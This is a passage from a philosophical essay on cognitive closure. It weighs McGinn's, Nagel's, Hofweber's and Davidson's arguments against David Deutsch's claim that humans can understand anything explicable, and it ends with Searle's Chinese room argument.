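This argument has less force because people understand much that their ancestors didn't need to. Hofweber's own example of something unlike the everyday world is the very small, and physicists have a detailed theory of it. Our ancestors had no use for number theory either. The argument gives no reason to think that human understanding, which already extends well beyond the tasks that shaped the brain, stops at any particular place.

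One of McGinn's examples illustrates the difficulty. He says it would be dogmatic to claim that humans can know everything at their present stage of evolution, and invites the reader to consider the same claim about Cro-Magnons, early modern humans who lived in Europe tens of thousands of years ago. A Cro-Magnon baby raised in a modern city could probably have learned physics at school. Cro-Magnon adults knew no physics because nobody had developed it, so their ignorance was not closure. A Cro-Magnon philosopher who argued that humans could never understand stars would have been wrong, despite having a lot of evidence.

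Charles Darwin expressed a different doubt in an 1881 letter that Vlerick and Boudry quote. He wondered whether anyone could trust the convictions of a mind that had developed from the minds of lower animals, and asked whether anyone would trust a monkey's convictions. Darwin was asking whether human beliefs are reliable. That is independent of closure, because a mind that can form every concept could still get most things wrong, and a closed mind could be right about everything it can consider.

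### From animals and children to ourselves

Writers have made the comparison with different animals. The astronomer Martin Rees suggests that parts of physical reality may be as far beyond human brains as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. In an essay excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert suspects that his dog cannot imagine that the metal can holding its food came from rocks. Hofweber's example is a honeybee, which can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece. He then imagines gods or aliens who look down on people as people look down on the bee and could list facts that no human can represent.

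Hofweber says it doesn't matter whether these aliens exist, because the facts would be there without them. But anyone who imagines aliens that know facts beyond human thought has already assumed that there are such facts. The imagined aliens make the conclusion easier to picture, but any evidence for it has to come from the real animals.

Wolpert's example of a paramecium, a single-celled organism, suggests that the gap in human understanding could be wider. A paramecium cannot understand the answers to questions, and it does not even know what a question is. If people are in a similar position, there might be some other activity, as basic to inquiry as asking questions, that no human has ever done or could do.

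Thomas Nagel's argument in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) starts closer to home, with people who keep a child's mind all their lives:

1. There could be a population of people whose minds never developed past childhood. They could talk and reason about many things, but never understand the general theory of relativity.
2. If they were the only people, relativity would still describe the world correctly.
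3. So there would be truths that nobody in that world could understand.
4. We have no guarantee that our own position is different. More capable beings might stand to us as ordinary adults stand to these people.

Nagel's example is better than the bee in one respect, because the childlike people have a language and a sense of what an explanation is, so nobody can dismiss the comparison by saying that they don't have thoughts. He argues only that there could be truths beyond us, and that what is real does not depend on what we can conceive. McGinn says that combining this realism with the view of minds he takes from Chomsky and Fodor gives a position very like John Locke's.

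The argument's weak point is its description of the childlike people. They might be unable to understand relativity however long they tried, or they might forget the beginning of an explanation before they reached the end. In the second case, more memory and patience would solve their problem, so their minds would not be closed in McGinn's sense. Nagel can stipulate that more time would not help, but he would then be assuming that minds with language can differ in this way, which Deutsch denies.

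### A scale or a threshold

Wolpert treats the comparison with animals as an induction. Every other species seems to have limits on what it can conceive, so humans probably do too. He uses a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for cases like this. If something has turned out the same way in all of *n* cases, and one knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it will do so again is

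(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

With 10 species, this gives 11/12, or about 92 per cent. With 1,000, it gives about 99.9 per cent.

Laplace's rule treats the next case as one more of the same kind. If a survey of 1,000 other species found that none could write, the rule would make it almost certain that humans cannot write either. But humans differ from other animals in the area the induction concerns, so the number of other species adds much less evidence than the formula implies.

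A defender of the induction can answer that writing is one particular ability, while every species has limits. A monkey can grasp more than a rat and still has limits, so the fact that humans can grasp more than monkeys doesn't show that humans have none. This reply is good if minds lie on a scale, as Hofweber supposes, with honeybees below us and other possible creatures above us. It would then be quite a coincidence if the scale ended with humans.

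Hofweber argues that what the world is like and what people can represent are two different things, so if they matched exactly, there ought to be a reason. He considers whether people were lucky, the world is simple enough, or reality somehow depends on human minds, and finds none of these a satisfying reason to expect a match. He concludes that, without a good explanation, we should expect some of reality to be beyond us.

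A threshold would provide a different explanation, as Turing's universal machine illustrates. Someone could examine a thousand single-purpose machines, find that each had jobs it could not do, and conclude that the next machine would too. If the next machine were universal, they would be wrong about what it could run. Deutsch's argument that humans can understand anything that can be explained depends on humans having made a similar jump. Ruling out closure this way would require showing both that humans have crossed a threshold and that no further threshold lies ahead.

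There is some evidence for the jump. In *What Is Language?* (2014), Chomsky reports the anthropologist Ian Tattersall's view that language emerged abruptly, probably between 50,000 and 100,000 years ago. Chomsky describes what emerged as an infinite power to associate sounds with ideas, housed in a finite brain. Wolpert also discusses a jump in human abilities about 50,000 years ago. Chomsky and Wolpert, who both argue for human limits, accept that something unusual happened to our species but don't think it removed every limit.

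Human minds may differ from those of most other species in their tendency to find tree structures in sequences. Fitch (2014) draws this conclusion in *Toward a Computational Framework for Cognitive Biology*, which reviews experiments on how animals learn patterns. He calls the tendency "dendrophilia", a love of trees. In "the rat that the cat chased escaped", for example, the clause "that the cat chased" is nested inside a longer sentence. The listener has to keep the rat in mind while hearing about the cat, and then connect the rat to "escaped".

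The theory of computation makes this difference precise. Some sequences consist of a number of As followed by the same number of Bs, such as AABB or AAABBB. A machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory cannot recognise all of these sequences, because with enough As it will lose count. A machine that also has a stack, a memory that works like a pile of plates, can recognise them. It adds a plate for each A, removes one for each B, and checks that none are left at the end. Fitch argues that human brains must have something equivalent to a stack.

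This would be a real threshold, because for sequences of unlimited length no number of extra states can replace the stack. But a creature can cross one threshold and still have another ahead of it. A machine with one stack cannot reliably recognise sequences in which a run of As is followed by equally long runs of Bs and Cs. With a second stack, it can compute anything a Turing machine can, and on the Church-Turing thesis no further addition extends the range of effective methods it can carry out. So computation has a final threshold, and a person with enough paper has already passed it. It is harder to say whether understanding has one too, and whether people have passed it.

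The evidence for a single human advance is also mixed. Fitch describes a difference from *most* other species, and humans could tend to look for tree structures without being the only animals that can find them. Cantlon (2024) reviews comparisons with other primates and finds that humans have advantages across many domains, including basic memory for objects, rather than in one special ability. This pattern fits a difference of degree better than the arrival of one new mechanism. A threshold is still possible, since a gradual gain in general ability could eventually let a species do something quite new, but nobody could infer one from this pattern alone.

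If minds lie on a scale, other animals are good evidence that humans have limits, though not of what those limits are. But they are poor evidence about us if humans have crossed a threshold that other animals have not. Comparing humans with other animals cannot by itself settle which is true.

### Whether the idea makes sense

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to ask how likely closure is, because the idea of closure has no clear content. Donald Davidson made the best-known argument of this kind in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974). He argued against the claim that other thinkers might have concepts so different from ours that we could not translate anything they said.

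Davidson asks what would entitle us to say that such beings had concepts at all. We recognise noises as speech by working out what the speaker believes and means, and we have to put this into our own words. If we could translate nothing, we would have no reason to think the noises were a language. He also thinks that we have no grasp of what it is for a sentence to be true that is independent of translation, so it doesn't help to say that the aliens' sentences are true but untranslatable. He concludes that we can't make sense of the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts.

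This argument is strongest against a complete failure of translation, which closure does not require. Hofweber's aliens could speak perfect English and still tell us there was one subject they had never managed to explain to a human. Davidson also questioned partial failures. He argued that we can recognise a difference in concepts only against a large background of agreement, and that even then we cannot sharply separate it from a difference in beliefs. But these aliens would share that background with us. We would have plenty of reason to think they had thoughts, and some reason to believe them when they said we were missing something.

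Nagel answers Davidson with the childlike people. One of them might suggest that there were truths beyond their understanding, and another might use Davidson's argument to reply that this made no sense, because nobody could translate such truths into their language. The second speaker would be wrong, since relativity would be one of those truths. Because the argument would lead them to a false conclusion, it cannot show that no truths are beyond our own understanding.

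I think a follower of Davidson could still object that Nagel can describe this case only because he and his readers understand relativity.

Nobody can describe our own case from a position of greater understanding, as we can describe the case of the childlike people. But the childlike people could not describe their own case that way either, so the lack of such a description does not show that no thoughts are beyond us.

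Hofweber's later argument is based on the meaning of words like "everything". He gives reasons to think that some facts are beyond human thought, then points out that these reasons all rely on an assumption about language. On the usual view, a phrase such as "that snow is white" refers to a thing, a proposition. "Every truth" then covers all true propositions, including any that people have no sentence for.

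The alternative, which Hofweber has defended elsewhere, is that these phrases don't refer to things. He compares them to "a unicorn" in "my daughter wants a unicorn". It follows that she wants something, even though there are no unicorns. Here "something" generalises over ways of completing "she wants …", without implying that what she wants exists. If talk about truths works like this, "humans can think every truth" sums up a long list: humans can think that snow is white, humans can think that grass is green, and so on for every true sentence in our language. Every item on the list is true because we can think whatever our own sentences express, so on this view humans can think every truth.

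Hofweber admits that this may look like a trick. He says there are good but not conclusive reasons to accept the view of language behind it, and that if the view is false, there probably are facts we cannot represent. His former student Krasimira Filcheva also rejects the usual way of stating the idea. In *The Ineffable and Its Many Manifestations* (2017), she argues that if parts of reality are beyond us, we should not say that there are facts or truths we cannot express.

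Nagel's childlike people are a problem for Hofweber's argument too. They could reason the same way in their own language and conclude that they can think every truth, yet they would never understand relativity. Hofweber's argument may show that one sentence about "every truth" is correct whenever anyone says it. But it leaves open the practical question of whether a mind could explain and predict things by a method it could never teach to a human, which we can ask without mentioning truths.

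### Why nobody can give an example

Hofweber counts a fact as beyond us in principle if a creature that understood it, and had also mastered our language, still could not communicate it to us. This excludes a full list of the distances between every two grains of sand on Earth, which no one will ever recite only because life is too short. It also excludes facts about a distant object that we cannot refer to, since an alien could tell us its name. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Wolpert suggests that contact with an alien intelligence might help people to escape their limits. Any idea they could learn in this way would have been undiscovered, but not closed to them in Hofweber's sense.

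He thinks the most likely obstacle is a missing structure. Many human thoughts attach a property to an object, as in "the apple is red". Others link two whole thoughts, as in "the apple fell because the branch broke", and a creature that could only attach properties to objects could not form them. Humans might lack some other way of putting thoughts together, and no new name or definition would supply it.

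To give an example of a thought humans cannot have, a person must complete the sentence "humans cannot think that …", and in doing so they think it. Hofweber, in a blog post for Oxford University Press (2017), imagines higher beings who could complete the sentence, though we could not. People can describe an idea without grasping it, as McGinn does when he speaks of the property that explains consciousness.

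Nobody can state a thought that is beyond human minds, whether or not such thoughts exist. The lack of examples is therefore not evidence for or against closure, and believers in closure cannot treat it as a sign of how deep the limit goes.

Gödel's theorem shows that some mathematical statements have no proof in a given system. Wolpert explains that results like this are not examples of thoughts beyond human minds, because mathematicians understand the statements perfectly well and only have difficulty proving them.

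Hofweber argues that some facts have no sentence of their own, and his argument doesn't require an example of such a fact. Every sentence is a finite string of words from a finite vocabulary, so one could put all possible sentences in a single numbered list. In the nineteenth century, Georg Cantor proved that no such list can include all the real numbers. For each real number, there is the fact that it is a real number. So there are more facts than sentences, and most of these facts are left without one. Hofweber allows that people can use one sentence to state different facts on different occasions, as with "I'll have another one of those", but doubts that this helps much with real numbers.

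This may be the most rigorous argument for facts beyond human thought, but it gives little support to Chomsky or McGinn. It applies equally to any mind that thinks in finite strings of symbols from a finite stock, however clever, so it doesn't show that humans are more limited than any other such mind. The facts that people miss are also all of a kind they already understand. For example, most real numbers have no name, but this doesn't impair anyone's understanding of mathematics.

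Hofweber also asks why, if there are facts beyond us, we never seem to run into them. Scientists do not regularly reach a point where they can tell that the next step is unthinkable. He answers with a comparison to the whole numbers, positive and negative. Adding, subtracting or multiplying any two of them always gives another whole number. A creature that could think only of whole numbers and these three operations would therefore never come across a fraction, even though there are infinitely many between 1 and 2. It would naturally suppose that there were no other numbers.

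Human thought might be closed off in the same way. People can usually state the possible causes and explanations of whatever they can describe, so they would never notice what was missing. This supports closure in general but fits poorly with McGinn's version, in which people can ask a question whose answer they cannot form. Hofweber's comparison suggests that a mind that can state a question can generally state its answer too, except when the question is about the limits themselves. If so, the real limits on human thought would be where nothing seems puzzling, and bafflement about consciousness would not be a sign of one.

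The comparison also shows that a small addition might be enough to overcome a limit on thought. If the creature acquired division, or just the number one half, it could think of fractions that were previously beyond it.

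## Deutsch's argument that humans can understand anything that can be explained

Hofweber's imaginary creature could think only of whole numbers, and it needed only division to be able to think of every fraction. Deutsch thinks our ancestors went through a similar change, acquiring an ability that let them understand every possible explanation. He thinks no other mind could understand more. He made this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and has defended it in interviews since.

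### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch thinks the aim of science is to find explanations, and that predictions are mainly useful for testing them. In *Surviving the Cosmos* (2016), an interview with the writer Sam Harris, he says that a typical theory's testable predictions are only a tiny part of what we learn from it about the world.

Deutsch calls an explanation good if it is hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The ancient Greeks said that winter comes because Demeter, the goddess of the harvest, grieves while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. Almost any part of this story could change and it would still account for winter just as well. Demeter could be angry instead of sad, or a different god could be missing. If the Greeks had learned that Australia has its summer during their winter, they could have added that Demeter chills only the places near her.

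The modern explanation of the seasons is that the Earth's axis tilts, so each hemisphere leans towards the Sun for half the year and away from it for the other half. The two hemispheres must therefore have opposite seasons. If Australia had its winter at the same time as Greece, nobody could save the theory by adjusting the tilt.

Deutsch gives a subtler example in *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant. Mercury did not move quite as Newton's theory of gravity predicted, and some people suggested that an unknown planet was responsible. As long as astronomers kept Newton's theory unchanged, they could work out where this planet had to be and how massive it was, and gradually rule it out. If they had changed the theory too, they could have put the planet anywhere. Deutsch says that infinitely many bad explanations always remain, but Einstein's theory of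 gravity was the only good one left.

Experts who agree on every prediction can still disagree about what explains it, so nobody can mechanically apply Deutsch's standard that good explanations are hard to vary. Deutsch, for example, thinks quantum mechanics makes perfect sense if one accepts the many-worlds interpretation, on which a particle takes every path open to it, each in a different universe. In Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, the science writer John Horgan objects that hardly any other physicists find this compelling, and asks whether it is then really an explanation. But the number of people who accept an explanation doesn't determine how hard it is to vary.

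Deutsch wants explanations, so he could not use Vlerick and Boudry's reply to McGinn, that an accurate theory is enough even if it never makes sense to anyone. Equations that only predicted what each brain was feeling would leave Deutsch as dissatisfied as McGinn.

### Reach and the jump to universality

People usually invent an explanation to solve a particular problem, but it may explain much more. Deutsch calls this its reach. Someone who used the tilt of the Earth's axis to explain winter in Greece would also have explained winter in Australia, and could predict seasons on Mars, whose axis is tilted too.

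In *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Deutsch compares explanations with the knowledge in genes. A bat's genome reflects the environment in which bats evolved, so someone who had never heard of the Earth's atmosphere might be able to infer it from the genome, but only a tiny part of the universe has affected it. Deutsch contrasts this with a bottle of champagne that a team searching for life on other planets might keep in the fridge to open if it finds any. To predict when the cork will come out, one would have to know whether there is life in some distant part of the galaxy. Deutsch says that anything in the physical world could affect that bottle, but only through somebody's explanations.

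Deutsch uses "jump to universality" for a change in which a system with a limited range comes to cover everything of its kind. Number systems have made such a jump. In Roman numerals with M as the largest symbol, a million takes a thousand Ms, and much larger numbers require either more Ms or new symbols. With ten digits whose value depends on their position, people can write any whole number using rules that are hardly more complicated.

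Deutsch gave his own washing machine as another example in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation hosted by the podcaster Joseph Walker. Half a century ago, the electronics in a washing machine could only run a washing machine. Manufacturers now find it cheaper to install a universal computer and program it for the job. Pinker replied that nobody should try to play video games on it. Deutsch agreed that screens and other connections to the outside world would always need specialised hardware, but said that the computation behind them could be general.

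### The argument in steps

Deutsch thinks that humans have made a jump of this kind in their ability to explain things. His main argument has two parts, one about the brain as hardware and one about the mind as software. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The human brain is a universal computer. Given enough time and memory, it could run any program that any physical object could run.
2. So another thinker's brain could differ from ours in what it can compute only through speed and memory.
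3. People can extend both, if necessary with the same technology that the other thinker uses.
4. If the other thinker had a special part that we lack, that part could only be another computer exchanging signals with the rest of the brain. An artificial device could compute the same signals for us.
5. So no difference in hardware could put an explanation permanently beyond us.
6. Any limit that remained would therefore be one that no added hardware could remove. Part of the world would be explicable only to superhuman minds.
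7. To claim this is to claim that the world is not explicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.
8. An appeal to the supernatural is always a bad explanation.
9. So we should reject the claim, and conclude that humans can understand anything that can be explained.

Deutsch makes much of this argument in reply to Martin Rees's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. He accepts that people may never explain everything, because they might destroy themselves first or fail to notice a solution that is right in front of them.

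### What the hardware can and cannot establish

Deutsch defends the claim about universal computers as part of physics. He says in Walker that a universal Turing machine and a universal quantum computer can compute the same functions from ordinary inputs to ordinary outputs. He told Carroll that, if quantum theory is true, this proves Turing's conjecture that nothing can compute more than a Turing machine can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, as we saw, is more cautious.

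This disagreement probably doesn't matter much here. Someone could use it to defend closure by proposing that an alien's brain performs a physical process that no Turing machine can imitate. But neither McGinn's argument nor the comparisons with rats and chimpanzees involve anything like that. As Deutsch remarks in Naval, people who imagine aliens with better computers than ours are not usually suggesting that quantum theory is wrong.

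On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch applies the argument about special parts to love as well as to mathematical insight. He makes a similar point about Data, the android in *Star Trek* who has emotions only when his emotion chip is plugged in. He says the chip could contain only more circuitry of the kind Data already has.

Suppose an alien understands consciousness because of a part that no human brain contains. By Deutsch's reasoning, engineers could build a device that performs the same function and connect it to a human brain. The resulting person might well understand consciousness. But McGinn could accept this, because he already allows that a different type of mind might find the answer easy. The argument shows that nothing about neurons prevents a brain from supporting such a mind, but not that an ordinary human mind could understand consciousness with only more time and more space for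 notes.

In the conversation with Pinker, Deutsch stresses that a universal machine also comes without the programs for most of the jobs it could do. A universal computer could speak any language, for example, but only if someone has created the knowledge of how to program it. Given enough memory, the chip in his washing machine could run a program that discovers theorems, but it will never write one. So universal hardware is not enough, even leaving aside whether running a program amounts to understanding. Humans must also be able to create any explanation, and Deutsch accepts that this is a separate claim about their software.

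Carroll asked Deutsch whether anyone had defined this second kind of universality as precisely as Turing defined the first. Deutsch said no, and argued that nobody could, because people can always invent new kinds of explanation, just as mathematicians can go beyond any fixed set of rules for what counts as a proof. Carroll suggested that we might then have a rigorous reason to think we will never have a rigorous definition, and Deutsch agreed.

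If Deutsch is right about this, he cannot show that humans are universal explainers in the way Turing showed that a computer can be universal. Turing could prove that one machine could compute anything the others could because he had defined exactly what the others were. Nobody can survey all possible explanations in this way and show that humans could create each of them, or prove that any two minds that can explain things can explain the same things.

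Deutsch calls his argument "watertight" in the interview with Carroll, but he was more cautious in chapter 7 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. He wrote there that other levels of universality could conceivably exist between a thinking machine and a universal explainer, but that he knew of no plausible argument for them and "tentatively" assumed there were none. The more cautious version seems closer to what his reasons support.

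### The cat that opens a door

Deutsch holds that the ability to create explanations does not come in degrees, although a creature with too little memory may find it hard to use. If he is wrong, there could be creatures that can explain some things but never others, and humans might be among them.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Deutsch on the Dwarkesh Podcast, offered a possible example of limited creativity. A cat that wants to get through a closed door climbs onto a countertop and jumps onto the handle, which opens the door. It has never seen another animal do this, so it seems to have guessed how the handle works and tested the guess. Patel said that if the cat's creativity is limited, human creativity could be limited too.

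Deutsch replied that behaviour can be new without being creative. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest has to find a path through an arrangement of trees that no wolf has ever seen. It manages because its genes contain a sophisticated program that takes in the surroundings and produces suitable behaviour. The same program would lead the next wolf to do the same thing in the same place. He thinks the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also make it jump onto a door handle.

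Deutsch contrasts this with a dog stuck in a bush. The dog can only shake itself, because it lacks the concept of making things temporarily worse to get out. Deutsch doesn't think the concept is complicated. Evolution could easily have given dogs a program for it if their ancestors had often faced this problem. But humans can sit round a campfire and tell each other about a wolf that almost ate them. He thinks telling such a story takes much less sophisticated programming than hunting does, but is creative in the same way as forming an explanation.

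Deutsch also uses the campfire as evidence. Bombardier beetles squirt boiling liquid at their enemies, and he can see how that evolved, since cold liquid would have helped a little and warm liquid a little more. In *David Deutsch: Knowledge Creation and The Human Race* (2023), an earlier interview with Ravikant, he says that no other species has evolved the ability to make a campfire because part of a campfire is useless. Evolution has no foresight, so each step must produce an organism that can survive. A person, however, can think through many steps that would be useless on their own. He therefore believes that any species that made campfires, including Neanderthals and *Homo erectus*, had the full human ability to explain.

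Deutsch may be right about the cat, but his explanation is fairly easy to vary. Patel said he could not imagine how a cat's ancestors would have acquired genetic knowledge about door handles. Deutsch suggested that they may have lived among undergrowth, which requires sophisticated programs to get through. If a cat did something cleverer, he could say that its inherited program was more sophisticated than anyone had realised. His explanation remains only a possibility until someone identifies the program and shows that it produced the behaviour.

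The campfires give some support for a threshold, since they suggest that our ancestors could do something evolution alone could not. But a creature with limited creativity might also invent the campfire. It could think through several useless intermediate steps and still be unable to reach some explanations.

Deutsch comes closer to arguing against limited creativity in a conversation with Pinker, where he uses electricity as an example. If someone in 1900 had asked what people would need to know to produce as much electricity as they wanted in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the properties of the uranium atom. A machine that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. He concludes that restricting a thinker to a chosen set of ideas will eventually stop its progress.

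This is a good reason not to restrict a thinker, but it doesn't show that limited thinkers are impossible. Before the machine reached its dead end, it might have explained magnets, steam engines and batteries. It would then be a mind that can explain many things but can never explain others, which Deutsch says cannot exist. McGinn thinks evolution has given us minds of this kind.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, offer an analogy that would support Deutsch's argument. An adding machine has rigid limits, while a universal computer can perform any computation that does not require infinite resources. They suggest that other animals may be like the adding machine and humans like the universal computer. But they present this only as a possibility worth considering, and an analogy with computers cannot show that explaining works in the same way.

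### A human mind in an ape's brain

Deutsch thinks an ape's brain is also a universal computer and could in principle run a mind like ours, so he needs to say why apes don't explain things. He thinks they have the wrong program. He told Carroll that only a few kilobytes of code separate us from the great apes, and that this code lets a human build up a completely different kind of mind.

Apes have much less memory than humans, but Deutsch doesn't expect this to prevent an ape's brain from supporting a person. He points out that he can play the piano and drive a car but uses neither skill while giving an interview. He adds that the experiment would be highly immoral because it would create a person inside inadequate hardware.

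The figure of a few kilobytes is a guess, since nobody knows what the code is. If it is correct, it helps explain how a small evolutionary change could have had such large effects. But if so little code separates apes from people, another few kilobytes might separate people from something else. Deutsch thinks there is nothing further to add. He cannot know this from code that nobody has identified, so he relies on his argument about the supernatural to rule out a further step.

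### Explicable, but not to us

Deutsch makes his central claim in chapter 3 of *The Beginning of Infinity*. He says the idea that some other minds can understand things we are qualitatively unable to understand is "just another claim that the world is not explicable". In the 2023 interview, he says that assuming there is a more powerful way of creating knowledge than ours is equivalent to invoking the supernatural.

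The inference would fail for a dog. No dog will ever understand the explanation of how to get out of the bush, but that does not make the bush inexplicable or supernatural. Deutsch can reply that people are different because they are universal explainers, and that whatever a universal explainer cannot explain has no explanation. But if the supernatural argument is meant to prove that humans are universal explainers, it is circular, because this reply assumes that they are.

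The argument works better as advice about which claims to take seriously. Once we allow a realm that only superhumans can explain, we can put anything we like in it. Deutsch says that we might as well have kept the myth of Persephone as our explanation of the seasons. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he illustrates the problem with the theory that a robot has just replaced the host, Dwarkesh Patel, and will say a fixed set of things for the next few minutes. Patel couldn't refute the theory by protesting, because the robot would protest too. Deutsch says that we need an explanation of why something is impossible before we take the claim seriously, and that calling it arrogant to think otherwise is not enough.

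Horgan thinks Rees's view is more scientific than Deutsch's, because we evolved to reproduce, not to understand black holes. Like the other arguments from evolution, this doesn't explain why any particular thing should be beyond us. Rees can reply that he said only that there *could* be such limits. Deutsch's demand for an explanation is reasonable when someone claims that something is impossible, but less reasonable when they say only that it might be.

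McGinn makes the stronger claim, so Deutsch's demand does apply to him. His property P, which explains how the brain produces consciousness, is a natural property and not supernatural in any ordinary sense. It has effects, and another sort of mind might understand it easily. Boudry and colleagues note that McGinn calls his position "transcendental naturalism" because he believes the answers are perfectly natural but beyond human abilities.

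He also gives reasons why we cannot reach P, first in his account of where human concepts come from and later in his claim that people understand only lawful combinations of parts. Either would explain why the human mind fails here but succeeds in physics. The theory about the robot is different because anyone could apply it to any person at any time.

McGinn therefore gives the kind of reason that Deutsch asks for, but Deutsch rejects the account of concepts it relies on. He told Harris that knowledge does not come to us through the senses. In his view, people guess at explanations to solve problems, and then criticise the guesses. If he is right, people could think of P without first finding it in the brain or in their own experience. They could guess at it, as they have guessed at other things that nobody has perceived.

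Deutsch's account leaves open whether humans can guess everything. Fodor argued that people can consider only hypotheses whose concepts they can acquire. Deutsch can fairly say that McGinn has not shown where human guessing stops, but McGinn can reply that Deutsch has not ruled out a limit.

Boudry and colleagues say that to reach his conclusion, McGinn would need to know what consciousness is, how the human mind works, and why the two do not match. They find this paradoxical because his own theory rules out knowing that much about consciousness. The requirement is fair, but the charge of paradox goes too far, because a person can know that a problem needs a different kind of explanation without being able to produce one.

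McGinn's explanation depends on the claim that consciousness doesn't fit the pattern of lawfully combined parts, which nobody has established. He also treated free will first as a confused concept and later as a real mystery, which suggests that his explanation is easy to vary. These are good grounds for Deutsch to reject the explanation as it stands, and the comparison with Persephone adds nothing to them.

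Patel asked Deutsch a similar question. He wanted to know whether Deutsch had a strong reason to reject the explanations some people have offered for why it is impossible in principle to say how physical interactions produce consciousness. Deutsch replied that each such claim is a bad explanation, and discussed as an example the claim that nobody can simulate a human brain. He did not examine any argument about how people form concepts.

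### Whether Deutsch meets his own demand

Deutsch also claims that something is impossible, namely a mind with an explanation that humans could never understand. By his own rule, he needs an explanation of why there could be no such mind. For hardware, he has one in the theory of computation. For software, he offered Carroll an argument from what he calls the principle of optimism, which is that everything the laws of physics do not forbid is possible with enough knowledge. The argument goes like this:

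1. Suppose that the laws of physics permit something, such as building a certain tower or a certain kind of society.
2. Suppose also that people could never achieve it, whatever program they ran in their brains.
3. Then we could propose, as a scientific theory, that the thing is impossible, and we could test this theory by trying.
4. If every possible attempt failed, the theory would in effect be a law of physics. So the laws would forbid the thing after all, which contradicts the first supposition.

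Deutsch thinks this shows that there is only one kind of explanatory universality, just as there is only one kind of computational universality. But the argument is about what people could *achieve*, and someone could build the tower by following an alien's instructions without understanding why it stays up. The second step also covers every program that a brain could run, including programs that no human mind would ever write. On Deutsch's view, an ape's brain could run them too, so if the argument proved that humans can understand everything, it would also prove that apes can.

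There are also regularities in what creatures can do that are not laws of physics. If Deutsch is right, dogs always fail to reason their way out of bushes because of the programs they have, and physics permits other programs. McGinn has called closure "a biological law", and a limit on human understanding could similarly be a fact about the programs we have.

### Laws that nobody could evaluate

Some limits have the kind of explanation Deutsch asks for. He says that almost all mathematical propositions are undecidable, meaning that nobody can settle whether they are true. This claim rests on an argument whose consequences we can examine, and he contrasts it with merely saying that it would be arrogant to expect to decide everything.

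On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch argued that we could understand the laws of nature even if they involved something undecidable. If a law of physics contained an undecidable function, he said, physicists would write "*f*(*x*)" in the equation. They could not work out its value, so they could not make some predictions, but they could still understand the properties of *f*, and therefore of the physical world.

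Suppose that someone numbered all computer programs, and that a particle turned left if program number *x* would eventually stop and right if it would run forever. No method can tell for every program whether it will stop, so physicists could not always predict the particle's direction. But anyone who knows what it means for a program to stop could understand the law, explain why some predictions were unavailable, and work out the answer for many particular programs.

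Newton's theory of gravity contained a constant whose value he did not know, and Henry Cavendish later devised an experiment to measure it. Deutsch says in Naval that Newton's discovery was not incomplete without this number, because the explanation was the same before and after the measurement.

This is a convincing reply to anyone who infers closure from undecidability. It also fits Deutsch's claim that no other mind could do better, since in his view an alien's computer could not evaluate *f* either. But physicists can understand *f* without evaluating it only because somebody has defined it. McGinn uses a letter too, P, but nobody has defined the property it stands for, and he claims that no human ever will. If he is right, writing "P" in an equation would not help anyone understand consciousness.

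Deutsch concedes to Carroll that there is a lot of mathematics we cannot discover, but conjectures that we can discover all the interesting parts. If "interesting" means interesting to humans, the conjecture is easier to believe, but it could be true even if a different mind would find something important in the mathematics we cannot discover.

### A thesis that no experiment could refute

When Patel asked Deutsch what could show that his view was false, Deutsch said it was a philosophical theory and no experiment could prove it wrong. He doesn't regard this as a defect, because he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who used testability to distinguish scientific theories from others. Popper did not think untestable theories were meaningless, and his own philosophy was untestable. Deutsch thinks people should judge a philosophical theory by criticising it as an explanation.

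Suppose that friendly aliens arrived with a theory of consciousness and spent a thousand years trying to teach it to us. If nobody understood it, McGinn would not be surprised. Deutsch could say that we needed more time or memory, or that we weren't motivated enough to learn it, which is how he explains why Brett Hall will never speak Mandarin. Any of these might be true, but if he can always choose one of them, his thesis is compatible with every failure to understand and starts to look easy to vary.

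McGinn's claim is easier to refute because it is more specific. He says humans will never understand consciousness, so he would be wrong if somebody explained it and other people could follow the explanation. That has not happened, and Deutsch never said it would.

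## Whether running any program means understanding anything

Part of Deutsch's case is about hardware. He says the brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory a person could run any program that an alien's brain could run. Whether this tells us anything about what a person could understand is the first point on which the two sides part. It is tempting to get from one to the other like this:

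1. A person with enough paper and time can run any program.
2. When an alien understands something, it does so because its brain is running some program.
3. So a person could run the program that makes the alien understand it.
4. So a person could understand it too.

McGinn could accept the first three steps. The fourth follows only if a person who runs a program gains whatever understanding the program produces. There is reason to doubt that, because Turing's clerk needs no insight to follow the rules.

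### The man in the Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers asked whether he ate the hamburger will say no, although the story doesn't include this. Schank's programs could answer similar questions because they contained a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers thought that a program like this literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the American philosopher John Searle offered a thought experiment to show that it did not.

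Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. People outside give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the second batch is a story, the third is a set of questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are the answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside could tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the story.

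Searle concludes that a computer running the same program also understands nothing, because it has nothing he lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes this from the broader conclusion that human minds are not computer-like systems.

Researchers at Berkeley replied that Searle is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger.

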